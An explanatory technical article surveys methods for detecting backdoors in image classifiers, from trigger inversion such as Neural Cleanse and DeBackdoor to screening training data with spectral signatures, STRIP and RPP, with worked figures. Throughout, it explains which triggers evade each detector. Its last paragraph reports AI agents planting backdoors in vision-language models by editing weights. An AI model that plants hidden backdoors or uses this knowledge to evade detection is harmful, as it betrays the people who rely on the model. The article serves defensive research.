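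Suppose a model has ten classes and the search returns masks with sums of 58, 61, 63, 55, 66, 60, 57, 64, 62 and 12. The median is 60.5. The distances from it are 2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 5.5, 5.5, 0.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 48.5, and their median is 3.0. The last class has an index of 48.5 / (1.4826 × 3.0), or about 10.9, far above the threshold of 2. The class with a sum of 55 has an index of only 1.2. In this model, any mask with a sum below about 51.6 would count as suspicious.

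The standard deviation would work less well because the outlier inflates it. The ten sums have a mean of 55.8 and a standard deviation of 14.9, so the last class is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. A single extreme value hardly changes the median or the MAD, but they fail if too many classes have a backdoor. If the first four sums were also 12, the median would be 34.5, the MAD would be 22.5, and the infected classes would each have an index of only 0.67.

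### What the search recovered

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and a clean version of each. They trained four of the models themselves, with a white square in the bottom right corner of 10% to 20% of the training images. The other two were face-recognition models from an earlier attack, called Trojan Attack, which computes its trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. In every backdoored model, the highest anomaly index was above 3, and in every clean model it was below 2. These are the mask sums for the target classes:

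| Model | Classes | Original trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

In the four models with a white square, the recovered trigger was in the same place as the original, though some pixels were missing and others had changed colour. *Neural Cleanse* gives two reasons: a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and the penalty on the mask removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need. In the two Trojan Attack models, the recovered trigger was in a different place, and its mask sum was less than a sixth of the original's. A recovered trigger is the smallest one the search found that activates the backdoor, so it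 may not look like the attacker's mark.

Even an inaccurate copy of the trigger can help to repair a model. Wang, Yao and colleagues took a sample of clean training images, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and trained each model on the sample for one epoch. The success rate of the original trigger fell from at least 97% to 6.7% or less in all six models. Training on clean images alone left it above 93% in the four models whose trigger was a white square.

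Four of the six tests flagged only the target class. The YouTube model had 23 false alarms among its other classes, and one of the Trojan Attack models had one. False alarms are to be expected with many classes, because about 2.3% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. With 1,283 classes, this would be about 29. (The clean YouTube model had none, so the mask sums evidently don't follow a normal distribution exactly.)

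The search time also grows with the number of classes. On the YouTube model, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang, Yao and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then completing only those for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and another 100 chosen at random.

### A search for the smallest adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is an adversarial example in the form of a sticker, computed to make a classifier assign any image to a chosen class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that Neural Cleanse does the same calculation when it searches for the smallest such patch for each class. Any image classifier has such a patch if the patch is allowed to be large enough. Neural Cleanse therefore assumes that a backdoor's patch is small and that the patches that work on a clean model are large.

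Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this assumption unstated, although *Neural Cleanse* nearly states it by arguing that a trigger must be small to escape notice. When the assumption fails, the test can give a false alarm because a small patch is enough to make a clean model predict some class, or it can miss a backdoor whose smallest patch is as large as the natural ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that such methods cannot find triggers that occur in unaltered images.

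### Which triggers break the assumption

Wang, Yao and colleagues measured how large a patch can get before the test fails. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, they enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the recovered mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. Uninfected classes require larger masks in a model with more classes, so the test can still detect a larger trigger.

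By the same measure, a faint blend over the whole image is a large trigger. At an opacity of 0.2 on a 32 by 32 image, its mask sum is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, more than the 196 of an opaque 14 by 14 patch. But Neural Cleanse can still detect some blends, because its search may find a smaller mask that activates the same backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* reports a mask sum of 575 for the target class after a blended attack, compared with 9,875 in a clean model.

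Triggers that work on only one source class are a more serious problem. Suppose a sticker makes the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but has no effect on other signs. Neural Cleanse uses images of all classes and requires the classification of more than 99% of them to change. The sticker's own small mask can't meet this requirement, so the mask has to grow until it also overrides the content of the other signs.

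*DeBackdoor* compares several detectors on these types of trigger and takes most of the figures for older methods from *FreeEagle*. The table gives the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected, with false alarms on at most 5% of clean models. "Any class" means that the trigger works on images of every class, and "one class" that it works on a single source class:

| Images | Patch, any class | Blend, any class | Filter, any class | Patch, one class | Blend, one class | Filter, one class |
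|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 70% | 13% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| German traffic signs | 100% | 100% | 51% | 21% | 33% | 4% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 75% | 68% | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | 83% | 90% | 32% | 23% | 13% | 28% |

On average, blends that work on any class were only slightly harder to detect than patches, but the test missed patches restricted to one source class in most models. Colour filters were also hard to detect. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, explain that inversion methods assume a fixed pattern of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in the style of the image. That assumption also fails when each image has its own trigger, as in Nguyen and Tran's attack, because there is no common mask to recover.

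An attacker can also plant several backdoors. Neural Cleanse's outlier rule became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes each had their own trigger, much as in the invented example with five small masks. The search still recovered the right trigger for each infected class. When nine white squares in different positions all led to the same class, one run found only one of them. Three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

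### Searching for an added change instead of a mask

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, search for an additive trigger v, where x' = clip(x + v), instead of a mask and a pattern. They measure v by its l1 or l2 norm, which suits faint triggers better than a mask sum does. In the earlier example of a uniform grey image, the opaque 3 by 3 patch and the whole-image blend have the same l2 norm, but their mask sums are 9 and 96. The blend is therefore over ten times as large as the patch by mask sum, the measure Neural Cleanse uses.

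Their method searches each pair of source class and target class separately, so it can find triggers that work on only one class:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Add v to clean images of the source class and calculate the average probability that the model gives to the target class.
3. Change v by a small step that raises this probability.
4. Stop as soon as the model assigns a set share of the images, such as 80%, to the target class, and record the size of v.

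This search needs no λ, because v starts at zero and grows only until it works. The result may not be the smallest possible change, but Xiang, Miller and Kesidis found that backdoor pairs need so much less change than other pairs that this doesn't matter.

A model with ten classes has 90 such pairs. The method converts each size into its reciprocal, so that suspiciously small changes become large values. If there is only one target class, at most nine pairs can belong to the backdoor. The defender therefore sets aside the nine largest values and fits a probability distribution to the other 81, allowing for the missing upper end. The test then calculates how likely it is that the largest of 90 values from this distribution would be at least as large as the one observed:

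p = 1 − G^90

Here G is the share of the fitted distribution that lies below the largest observed value. If a single clean pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding that value, p is 1 − 0.999^90, or about 0.086, and the model passes at the usual threshold of 0.05. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, p is about 0.009 and the test flags the model. Unlike the fixed threshold in Neural Cleanse, this calculation accounts for the number of comparisons.

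Classes that a model already confuses can cause false alarms. If the model labels many unaltered cat images as dogs, a small change v is enough to raise that share to 80%. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis correct for this by recording how the share of wrong answers grows with the size of v. They extend that curve backwards to estimate the size of change that would produce the existing confusion, then add it to the size of v.

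The method is not designed for visible objects such as glasses. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) presents a companion method for these, which also doesn't assume a shape, a location or a number of source classes.

The additive search can also help a trainer who still has the training images. Subtracting the recovered v from a poisoned image roughly restores the original, so the model tends to predict the source class again, whereas subtracting it from a clean image of the target class should change little. In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) used a search based on this difference to remove suspicious images from CIFAR-10. Retraining the model without them reduced the attack success rate to 4.9% or less.

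### Testing whether recovered triggers transfer

A single trigger can have several target classes. In one of the BadNets experiments, the trigger made the model classify every digit as the next one. Searching each ordered pair of classes for a small change that moves images from the first class to the second can find such a backdoor, but some pairs in a clean model also need only a small change. With 43 classes there are 1,806 pairs, so a few are likely to need unusually small changes even without a backdoor.

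Xiang, Xiong and Li designed *UMD* to separate the planted shortcuts from the natural ones. They use the fact that all the backdoor pairs share one trigger. If the trigger recovered for turning 3 into 4 also turns 7 into 8, the two pairs probably belong to the same backdoor. A natural shortcut from 3 to 8 is likely to depend on the shapes of those digits, so it should do little for other pairs. The method has four steps:

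1. Recover a trigger for every pair of source and target classes.
2. Apply each recovered trigger to images from the source class of every other pair, and measure how many end up in that pair's target class. This share is the transferability.
3. Build a group of pairs whose triggers transfer well within the group and poorly outside it, with each source class appearing at most once.
4. Compare the typical trigger size inside the group with the sizes outside it, using the median and the MAD.

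The MAD in step 4 is computed only from pairs outside the group, so the backdoor cannot distort it. The threshold rises with the number of pairs. It is about 3.2 for a ten-class model with ten pairs in the group, and about 4.0 for a 43-class model with 43 pairs in the group.

Xiang, Xiong and Li tested UMD on 280 backdoored classifiers, some with a coloured patch in a random position and others with a large, X-shaped additive pattern. UMD ran both the mask search and the additive search, using no more than 20 clean images per class, and flagged a model if either found a backdoor. The table compares it with Neural Cleanse and with the additive method of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis. "All to one" means that every class leads to the same target, and "all to all" that each class has a different target. The figures are the share of models that each method judged correctly:

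| Images | Models | Neural Cleanse | Additive search | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | All to one | 55% | 55% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | All to all | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| German traffic signs | Clean | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| German traffic signs | All to one | 85% | 65% | 95% |
| German traffic signs | All to all | 35% | 55% | 100% |
| Imagenette | Clean | 90% | 80% | 80% |
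| Imagenette | All to one | 85% | 60% | 90% |
| Imagenette | All to all | 15% | 0% | 100% |

Neural Cleanse and the additive search did worst on the all-to-all attacks, which violate their assumption of a single target class. The additive search also wrongly flagged 80% of the clean traffic-sign models, though its p-value should have limited false alarms to about 5%. Both methods' all-to-one scores were low partly because the attacks used a mix of trigger types and each method was designed for only one.

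In a further test on CIFAR-10, a search over all pairs without the transfer test flagged all ten clean models as backdoored, while UMD, which includes the transfer test, flagged one. UMD's false-alarm rate was still 10% to 20%, above the 5% target, although ten clean models are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

### Searching without the model's weights

Gradient descent requires access to the weights, but a company may supply a model as a program that only returns probabilities. *DeBackdoor* addresses this case with a search that only runs the model and can work with 32 clean images.

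The defender looks for a trigger with a high attack success rate. That rate is a poor guide for a search because it changes only when an image switches class, and most small improvements to a trigger don't switch any. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoother score. For each image, δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability among the other classes. The score is the average of

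1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

This λ, which is unrelated to the mask penalty, sets how closely the score resembles the ordinary success rate. At λ = 10, for example, if an image's δ improves from −0.4 to −0.2, its score rises from 0.02 to 0.12, although the model's answer doesn't change.

The search uses simulated annealing, a standard method for problems with many dead ends. For a patch, it works as follows:

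1. Start with a random patch and calculate its score.
2. Make a random change to one of its pixels, its shape or its position.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change anyway with a certain probability, which is high at first and approaches zero.
4. Repeat for about 10,000 steps, then start again with another target class.

DeBackdoor's search accepts some changes that make the patch worse early on, so it can move past a patch that no single change would improve. For blend, warp and noise triggers, it varies the trigger's settings instead. It evaluates each class by its own score, so it does not depend on one mask being smaller than the rest.

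DeBackdoor's main test used 2,000 clean and backdoored models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. They included convolutional networks and vision transformers, with patch and blended triggers. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. DeBackdoor reached 1.0 for blended triggers on all four datasets and for patches on three of them. It outperformed all 39 competition entries, the best of which had learned from the weights of 1,000 example models.

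The exception was patches on handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 0.9. Some of these triggers were 10 by 10 pixels on 28 by 28 images, so the search had to allow patches large enough to change one digit into another. In clean models, it mostly found patches in the middle of the image, where the digit is. Whenever DeBackdoor identified the wrong target class, it chose 8, probably because a few extra strokes turn many other digits into an 8. False alarms like this are expected under the smallest-patch argument.

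DeBackdoor, modified to search images of one class at a time, did much better than Neural Cleanse on triggers with a single source class. It detected 88% to 100% of the patches and 76% to 100% of the blends, with false alarms on at most 4% of clean models. It also found every backdoor in a test with natural features as triggers, such as a green meadow behind a ram, while Neural Cleanse found none. So Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's objection about natural triggers may not apply to every inversion method.

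A defender checking a single model can reach the wrong verdict even when the detection method has a perfect AUROC. In tests on LIRA, an attack that changes each pixel by at most one step, the average score on CIFAR-10 was 75% for backdoored models and 16% for clean ones. The two groups were easy to separate, but at the 95% threshold that *DeBackdoor* uses for warps, the average backdoored model would be judged clean. A defender without other models for comparison would have to guess a lower threshold.

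The search for a patch on a traffic-sign transformer takes about a minute per class, or about 43 minutes for all 43 classes. Checking each of the 1,806 ordered pairs of classes separately would take about 30 hours on one processor. DeBackdoor also depends on a list of trigger types and may miss any type not on it.

### Where inversion still fails

The TrojAI programme tested inversion more widely. Reese and colleagues report that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds, with AUROC values of 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds on object detectors. They also found that it needs a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and that it works less well when one class has several triggers or when the trigger looks like ordinary image content.

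Two attacks from 2026 show that stronger searches have not removed these limits. Neither Neural Cleanse nor DeBackdoor detected the faint whole-image pattern in *Checkerboard*. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, August 2026) reported that both methods also miss backdoors with deliberately low success rates.

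## Finding poisoned images in the training data

Neural Cleanse and other inversion methods need only a finished model. A defender who trains the model can also search the training set for poisoned images and remove them. Most methods for doing this train a preliminary model on the suspect data, and that model learns the backdoor. The defender uses it only to examine the images, then discards it and trains a new model on the remaining images.

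### A direction in the features

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the kind of feature trace that Tajalli and colleagues later measured. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. For each class, run every image with that label through the network and record its features in one of the last layers.
3. Subtract the class average from each image's features, and find the direction in which the results vary most.
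4. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction.
5. In every class, remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of images that the attacker could have poisoned.
6. Train a new network on the rest.

Suppose the attacker has labelled trucks with a patch as birds. In the network's features, real birds spread out around one centre and patched trucks around another. If the centres are far enough apart, the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from one to the other, and the smaller group lies at the far end. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups separate almost completely if

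(distance between the centres)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction. If the attacker has poisoned 5% of the class, a distance of about 11σ is enough. At 1%, the formula gives about 24σ, so a small number of poisoned images is harder to find.

The tests used CIFAR-10, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. With 500, the method left at most 7 of them in the training set when the network was a ResNet, but 23 in one test with a VGG network. With 250 and a ResNet, it usually left 10 or fewer, but in the worst case it left 57. That attack had worked on only 74% of triggered images, so the network had learned the trigger less well and its features separated poisoned images from clean ones less clearly. Even with those 57 images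 left in, the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

The same calculation failed on raw pixels because photographs vary so much that a small mark adds almost nothing to the variation. Training amplifies the mark, since the mark alone is enough to predict the label.

The method discards many clean images. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, the defender removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at least 93% are clean. This hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, which stayed between 92.2% and 93.0% in the main tests. In practice, a defender also has to guess the limit.

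### Overlaying other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, designed their test for a customer who has bought a finished model and wants to check each incoming image. Later researchers applied it to training images as well. It works as follows:

1. Take the image to be checked and blend it with each of N clean images, for example N = 100.
2. Run the model on the N blends.
3. Calculate the entropy of each prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is, and average the N results.
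4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

The entropy of one prediction is −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ, where yᵢ is the probability of class i. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and about 3.3 when ten classes are equally likely. Blending a bird image with a ship image usually produces a prediction with high entropy. If the bird image contains a trigger, the model keeps predicting the target class with high confidence, so the entropy stays low. The defender flags images whose entropy is below a threshold, which is set by measuring the entropy of clean images and choosing a value that only, say, 1% of them fall below.

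STRIP and spectral signatures both work well on opaque patches. An opaque patch puts the same pixels into every poisoned image, so it moves their features in much the same direction, which spectral signatures can detect. It also stays visible when STRIP overlays a clean image y. If y gets half the weight, the pixels under the patch become ½p + ½y, which is the mask equation with α = 0.5. The trigger keeps half its opacity, and the competing object also loses half its contrast. A blend that starts at α = 0.1 falls to 0.05, where the model is less likely to respond.

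In the original tests, though, STRIP detected even faint triggers well. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it missed only 0.1% of images with a patch at an opacity of 0.1. It also perfectly separated clean images from those with a Hello Kitty pattern over the whole picture at an opacity of 0.3. Triggers of that size can defeat Neural Cleanse. The margin was narrow, however, with a lowest clean entropy of 0.0035 and a highest triggered entropy of 0.0024. STRIP did worst with a square of nine pixels on handwritten digits, missing 1.85% of triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

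Triggers that work on only some source classes are a problem for both STRIP and Neural Cleanse. Gao and colleagues trained a model whose trigger worked on seven classes of CIFAR-10 but rarely on ships or trucks. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed on average, but a defender without examples of triggered images could not reliably set a threshold between them.

### The smallest part that preserves the output

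Spectral signatures compare an image with the rest of its class. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, instead ask how much of a single image the model needs. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, searches for an array q with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a random colour z:

x_kept = q ⊙ x + (1 − q) ⊙ z

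The search minimises the sum of three terms:

|f(x) − f(x_kept)| + a × |q| + b × TV(q)

The first term is the difference between the model's outputs on the full image and on the reduced one. The outputs can be the scores from the last layer or the features from an earlier one. The second term is the sum of the values in q, so it penalises keeping more pixels. TV(q), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring values and favours smooth shapes over scattered dots. The weights a and b balance the terms. The random colour changes at every step of the search. If it were always black, replacing a black pixel would leave the image unchanged, even if that pixel mattered to the model's output.

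To reproduce the model's output for a clean picture of a bird, the mask q has to keep much of the bird. For a picture of a truck with a trigger patch and the label "bird", a few pixels of the patch are enough. The defender therefore flags images for which the sum of q is unusually low.

This detection method also works on triggers that cover the whole image, because the model needs only a small part of them. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by cutting eight whole-image triggers down to about 40% of the image in the training data, then testing with the full triggers. The attacks worked about as well as before, and three worked slightly better. The number of pixels a trigger changes (its l0 size) can therefore be much larger than the number the model uses.

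The main experiments covered 12 attacks, six network architectures and three datasets, with 5% of all training images poisoned. The figures below are AUROC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The first five rows are for CIFAR-10 training images, and the last is an average over all attacks and datasets.

| Trigger | Spectral signatures | STRIP | Cognitive Distillation |
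|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Whole-image blend | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Warp | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Different for each image | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Colour filter | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

STRIP was best on the patch, but Cognitive Distillation was much more consistent. The test may partly explain the low scores for spectral signatures. Huang and colleagues attribute them to the defender not knowing the target class. AUROC is also calculated from a single ranking of all images, whereas Tran and colleagues compare images only within a class.

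A low score does not prove that anyone tampered with an image. Huang and colleagues examined the celebrity photographs for which a gender classifier needed the fewest pixels. In these images, blond hair and heavy make-up were the attributes most strongly linked to gender. The model had learned these shortcuts from ordinary data, much like the "natural" trojans that Reese and colleagues describe.

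### Pixels that hardly vary

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (June 2025) describes a method for recovering a fixed trigger directly from the training images. The method uses the fact that a trigger reduces pixel variance across the poisoned images. In the mask equation, each pixel under the trigger is (1 − α)x + αp, and p is the same in every poisoned image, so the pixel's variance is (1 − α)² times what it would be without the trigger. The variance falls to zero for an opaque patch and to 25% of its original value at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1 it is still 81%, so a faint trigger barely stands out.

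The defender does not know which images are poisoned, so the procedure starts with a rough guess:

1. Train a very small network on the suspect data. It has enough capacity to learn a simple trigger but not to recognise objects well. In each class, select the 20 images that it classifies correctly with the most confidence.
2. Find the pixel that most influences the network's answer on these images. If its influence is distributed differently in the images that the network finds hardest, treat the class as suspicious.
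3. In each suspicious class, keep the pixels that both influence the answer and vary little among the 20 images. These form the mask, and their average colours form the pattern.
4. Put the recovered trigger on images from other classes, and discard it if it does not change the network's answers.
5. Train a detector for each remaining trigger, using examples with random opacities between 0.1 and 1.
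6. Run the detectors on the training set and flag the images they recognise.
7. Train a clean model, using what the detectors found.

This procedure needs no trusted clean images, and it shows the defender what the trigger looks like. The tests used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, with 10% of all training images poisoned. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned images found with the share of flagged images that are poisoned. "One target" means all poisoned images have the same label, and "all targets" means every class is the target for images from another class.

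| Opacity | CIFAR-10, one target | TinyImageNet, one target | CIFAR-10, all targets | TinyImageNet, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 93.6% | 66.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 98.1% | 91.7% | 42.6% |
| 0.2 | 96.9% | 93.6% | 72.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 93.3% | 83.1% | 56.2% | 0.0% |

The method worked well with one target, even at an opacity of 0.1, but failed on faint triggers when all 200 classes of TinyImageNet were poisoned. This may be partly because each class then has about 50 poisoned images, and the procedure searches only a fifth of the training set for triggers, which leaves about 10 poisoned images per class. At least half of the 20 images it selects would be clean, which raises the variance under the trigger.

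A poisoning rate of 10% is also far above the 0.3% that was enough for Tajalli and colleagues' patch to work on CIFAR-10, and these experiments do not cover rates that low.

### Measuring stability under noise

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, present a detector for which they also claim a mathematical guarantee. RPP stands for randomized probability perturbation. The defender adds random noise to an image and measures how much the preliminary model's probabilities change:

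1. Run the preliminary model on the image and record the probability of each class.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and run the model again.
3. Record the largest change in any class probability.
4. Do this three times and average the results to get the image's score.
5. Calculate the same score for 100 trusted clean images, and take the sixth-lowest as the threshold.
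6. Flag every training image with a score at or below the threshold.

If noise lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.99 to 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90, the score is 0.05. A clean image whose top probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 scores 0.57. On balanced data the threshold was around 0.5, so only the first image would count as poisoned.

Step 5 limits false alarms. If a clean training image behaves like the 100 trusted ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest six is 6/101, or 5.9%.

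Lin and colleagues focused mainly on datasets where some classes are much larger than others, which is common in practice. They compared RPP with 12 other methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of poisoned images that three of the methods found, followed by the share of clean images they wrongly flagged. In the unequal sets, one class has 100 times as many images as each of the other nine.

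| Classes | Trigger | Spectral signatures | STRIP | RPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Chessboard | 93.1% / 5.6% | 98.5% / 10.3% | 98.5% / 5.9% |
| Equal | Blend | 91.8% / 4.9% | 84.4% / 15.6% | 98.8% / 6.1% |
| Equal | Warp | 59.6% / 8.8% | 13.3% / 29.9% | 93.7% / 6.5% |
| Equal | Narcissus (clean-label) | 12.1% / 8.5% | 0.0% / 0.8% | 96.1% / 19.6% |
| Unequal | Chessboard | 29.7% / 5.3% | 49.5% / 22.4% | 100% / 9.2% |
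| Unequal | Blend | 29.5% / 6.7% | 37.6% / 29.1% | 79.9% / 16.3% |
| Unequal | Warp | 30.6% / 5.5% | 7.9% / 16.2% | 70.3% / 24.9% |
| Unequal | Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.0% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 67.4% / 18.7% |

Spectral signatures and STRIP work on simple triggers in balanced data but do badly on warps and the clean-label attack. When the classes are unequal in size, these two methods and RPP all lose accuracy on most triggers. RPP loses the least, probably because it scores each image separately instead of relying on statistics for a whole class.

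### What the radius guarantees

According to Lin and colleagues, RPP is certain to detect a poisoned image if the l2 size of the trigger, s, is at least

R = σ × [Φ⁻¹(p − τ) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

Here p is the probability the model gives the target class for the triggered image, τ is the detection threshold, and q is an upper limit on how often the model assigns the image to the target class when the image has noise but no trigger. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from the formula for success rates, so it turns a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. For example, with σ = 1, p = 0.99, τ = 0.5 and q = 0.2, R is −0.03 + 0.84, or about 0.8.

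The proof supports a different conclusion. It has four steps:

1. Without the trigger, noisy copies of the image land in the target class with a probability of at most q.
2. The trigger shifts all these copies by a distance s. This can raise the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + s/σ) at most.
3. Without noise, the triggered image has the probability p. Noise therefore lowers it by at least p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + s/σ), and the image's score is at least that high.
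4. If the score is no higher than τ, it follows that s ≥ R.

RPP can flag a poisoned image only if the trigger's size is at least the radius R, so it misses all smaller triggers. It can also miss larger ones, because an image whose trigger stops working when noise disturbs it would get a high score and pass the test. Experiments are needed to measure how often RPP detects triggers larger than R.

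The argument also assumes that noise makes the triggered image less likely to be classified as the target class, which held for at least 99.6% of the poisoned images that Lin and colleagues checked. It further assumes that the preliminary model has learned the backdoor and that the attacker has not altered the trusted images. Calculating the radius R requires p, which cannot be calculated without the trigger, so a defender cannot work out R for an unknown attack.

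### Triggers too small to find and too small to work

The lower limit on detection matters little if triggers below it don't work. Lin and colleagues tested nine attacks on handwritten digits, using triggers of l2 size below 0.8 and poisoning 0.3% of the training images. When every class had the same number of images, the attacks succeeded between 14% and 36% of the time. When one class was 200 times as large as each of the others, seven attacks stayed below 50%, but the warp reached 55% and one image-specific trigger reached 53%.

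For comparison, if Lin and colleagues also scale pixels from 0 to 1, the white 3 by 3 patch in the earlier worked example would cross 0.8 at an opacity of about 0.44.

In a further test on the digits, they increased the size step by step, again with 0.3% of the images poisoned. They measured detection only where the attack worked more than half the time:

| l2 size | Attack success, equal classes | Poisoned images found | Attack success, one class 100 times larger | Poisoned images found |
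|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3% | – | 23.0% | – |
| 2 | 33.7% | – | 39.6% | – |
| 3 | 35.6% | – | 52.1% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 39.2% | – | 100% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 52.3% | 73.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |

The attack and the detector improve together, since both depend on how strongly the model responds to the trigger. At this poisoning rate, RPP finds at least half of the poisoned images at every trigger size where the attack works well.

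The smallest effective trigger size, however, depends on how many images the attacker poisons, because poisoning more images can make up for a weaker trigger. Going from 0.3% to 10% is a 33-fold increase, which should reduce the required strength by a factor of 5.8 or 2.4 under the two power laws of Seddik and Seddik. When Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, triggers smaller than 0.8 worked more than 90% of the time.

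RPP still found 99.7% of these poisoned images when the classes were the same size, but it also flagged 15.9% of the clean ones. The proof implies that the radius was below 0.8 for most of these poisoned images, unless one of its assumptions failed. The radius varies between images, so 0.8 is only a rough guide. RPP found 71.0% of the poisoned images when one class was 100 times larger, and 46.5% when it was 200 times larger.

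The remaining gap is therefore a small trigger in many images of a dataset with very unequal class sizes. Poisoning many images can leave enough wrong labels for a person to notice. In a balanced CIFAR-10 set, poisoning 10% means 5,000 images, so if they all came from other classes, half of the pictures in the target class would have the wrong label. Anyone who looked at a few dozen of them would notice. If the target class were already very large, the wrong labels would be a smaller share of it and easier to overlook.

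### Clean images, false alarms and computing time

Each of the five methods requires something different from the defender:

| Method | Trusted clean images | Work before the final training run |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | None, but a limit on the number of poisoned images | One training run and one calculation per class |
| STRIP | A small set | One training run and 10 to 100 predictions per image |
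| Cognitive Distillation | None for training data | One training run and a separate search for each image |
| Variance-based defence | None | Several small networks and a detector for each suspicious class |
| RPP | About 100 | One training run and four predictions per image |

A person could check a hundred trusted images by hand, but the images have to resemble the clean training data. The false-alarm limit for RPP is about 6%, yet the measured rate reached 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on TinyImageNet when the classes were unequal. When the trusted images had the same class proportions as the CIFAR-10 training set, the rate was between 3.0% and 12.4%. The preliminary model was also trained on the training images but not the trusted ones, so its outputs may be more stable on the training images, and this mismatch may contribute to the false alarms too.

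A false-alarm rate of 6% is high when poisoned images are rare. Suppose 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and RPP finds 98.5% of them while flagging 5.9% of the clean ones. The defender gets a list of about 3,090 images, of which 148 are poisoned. Discarding the list removes about 6% of the data, which is usually acceptable. But if the flagged clean images come mainly from small classes, discarding them could remove much of what the model needs to learn those classes.

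Computing time is modest for small images. On one data-centre graphics processor, Lin and colleagues trained the preliminary CIFAR-10 model in under 10 minutes and checked each image in 0.016 seconds, or about 14 minutes for all 50,000. Training a vision transformer on ten classes of larger photographs took 2.4 hours. STRIP needed only 10 overlays per image on traffic signs, which added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6.

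Stopping the preliminary training early saves time but weakens detection. On balanced CIFAR-10, RPP found 88% of the poisoned images after 20 epochs and 98.5% after 100, as the model's response to the trigger became more reliable.

### Backdoors without poisoned images

Screening the data protects only a defender who trains the model on that data. A supplier who provides training images with a finished model could hand over a clean set unrelated to the backdoor. Data screening also cannot find a backdoor that someone planted by editing the model's weights. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, November 2026) reports experiments in which AI agents planted backdoors in vision-language models this way.
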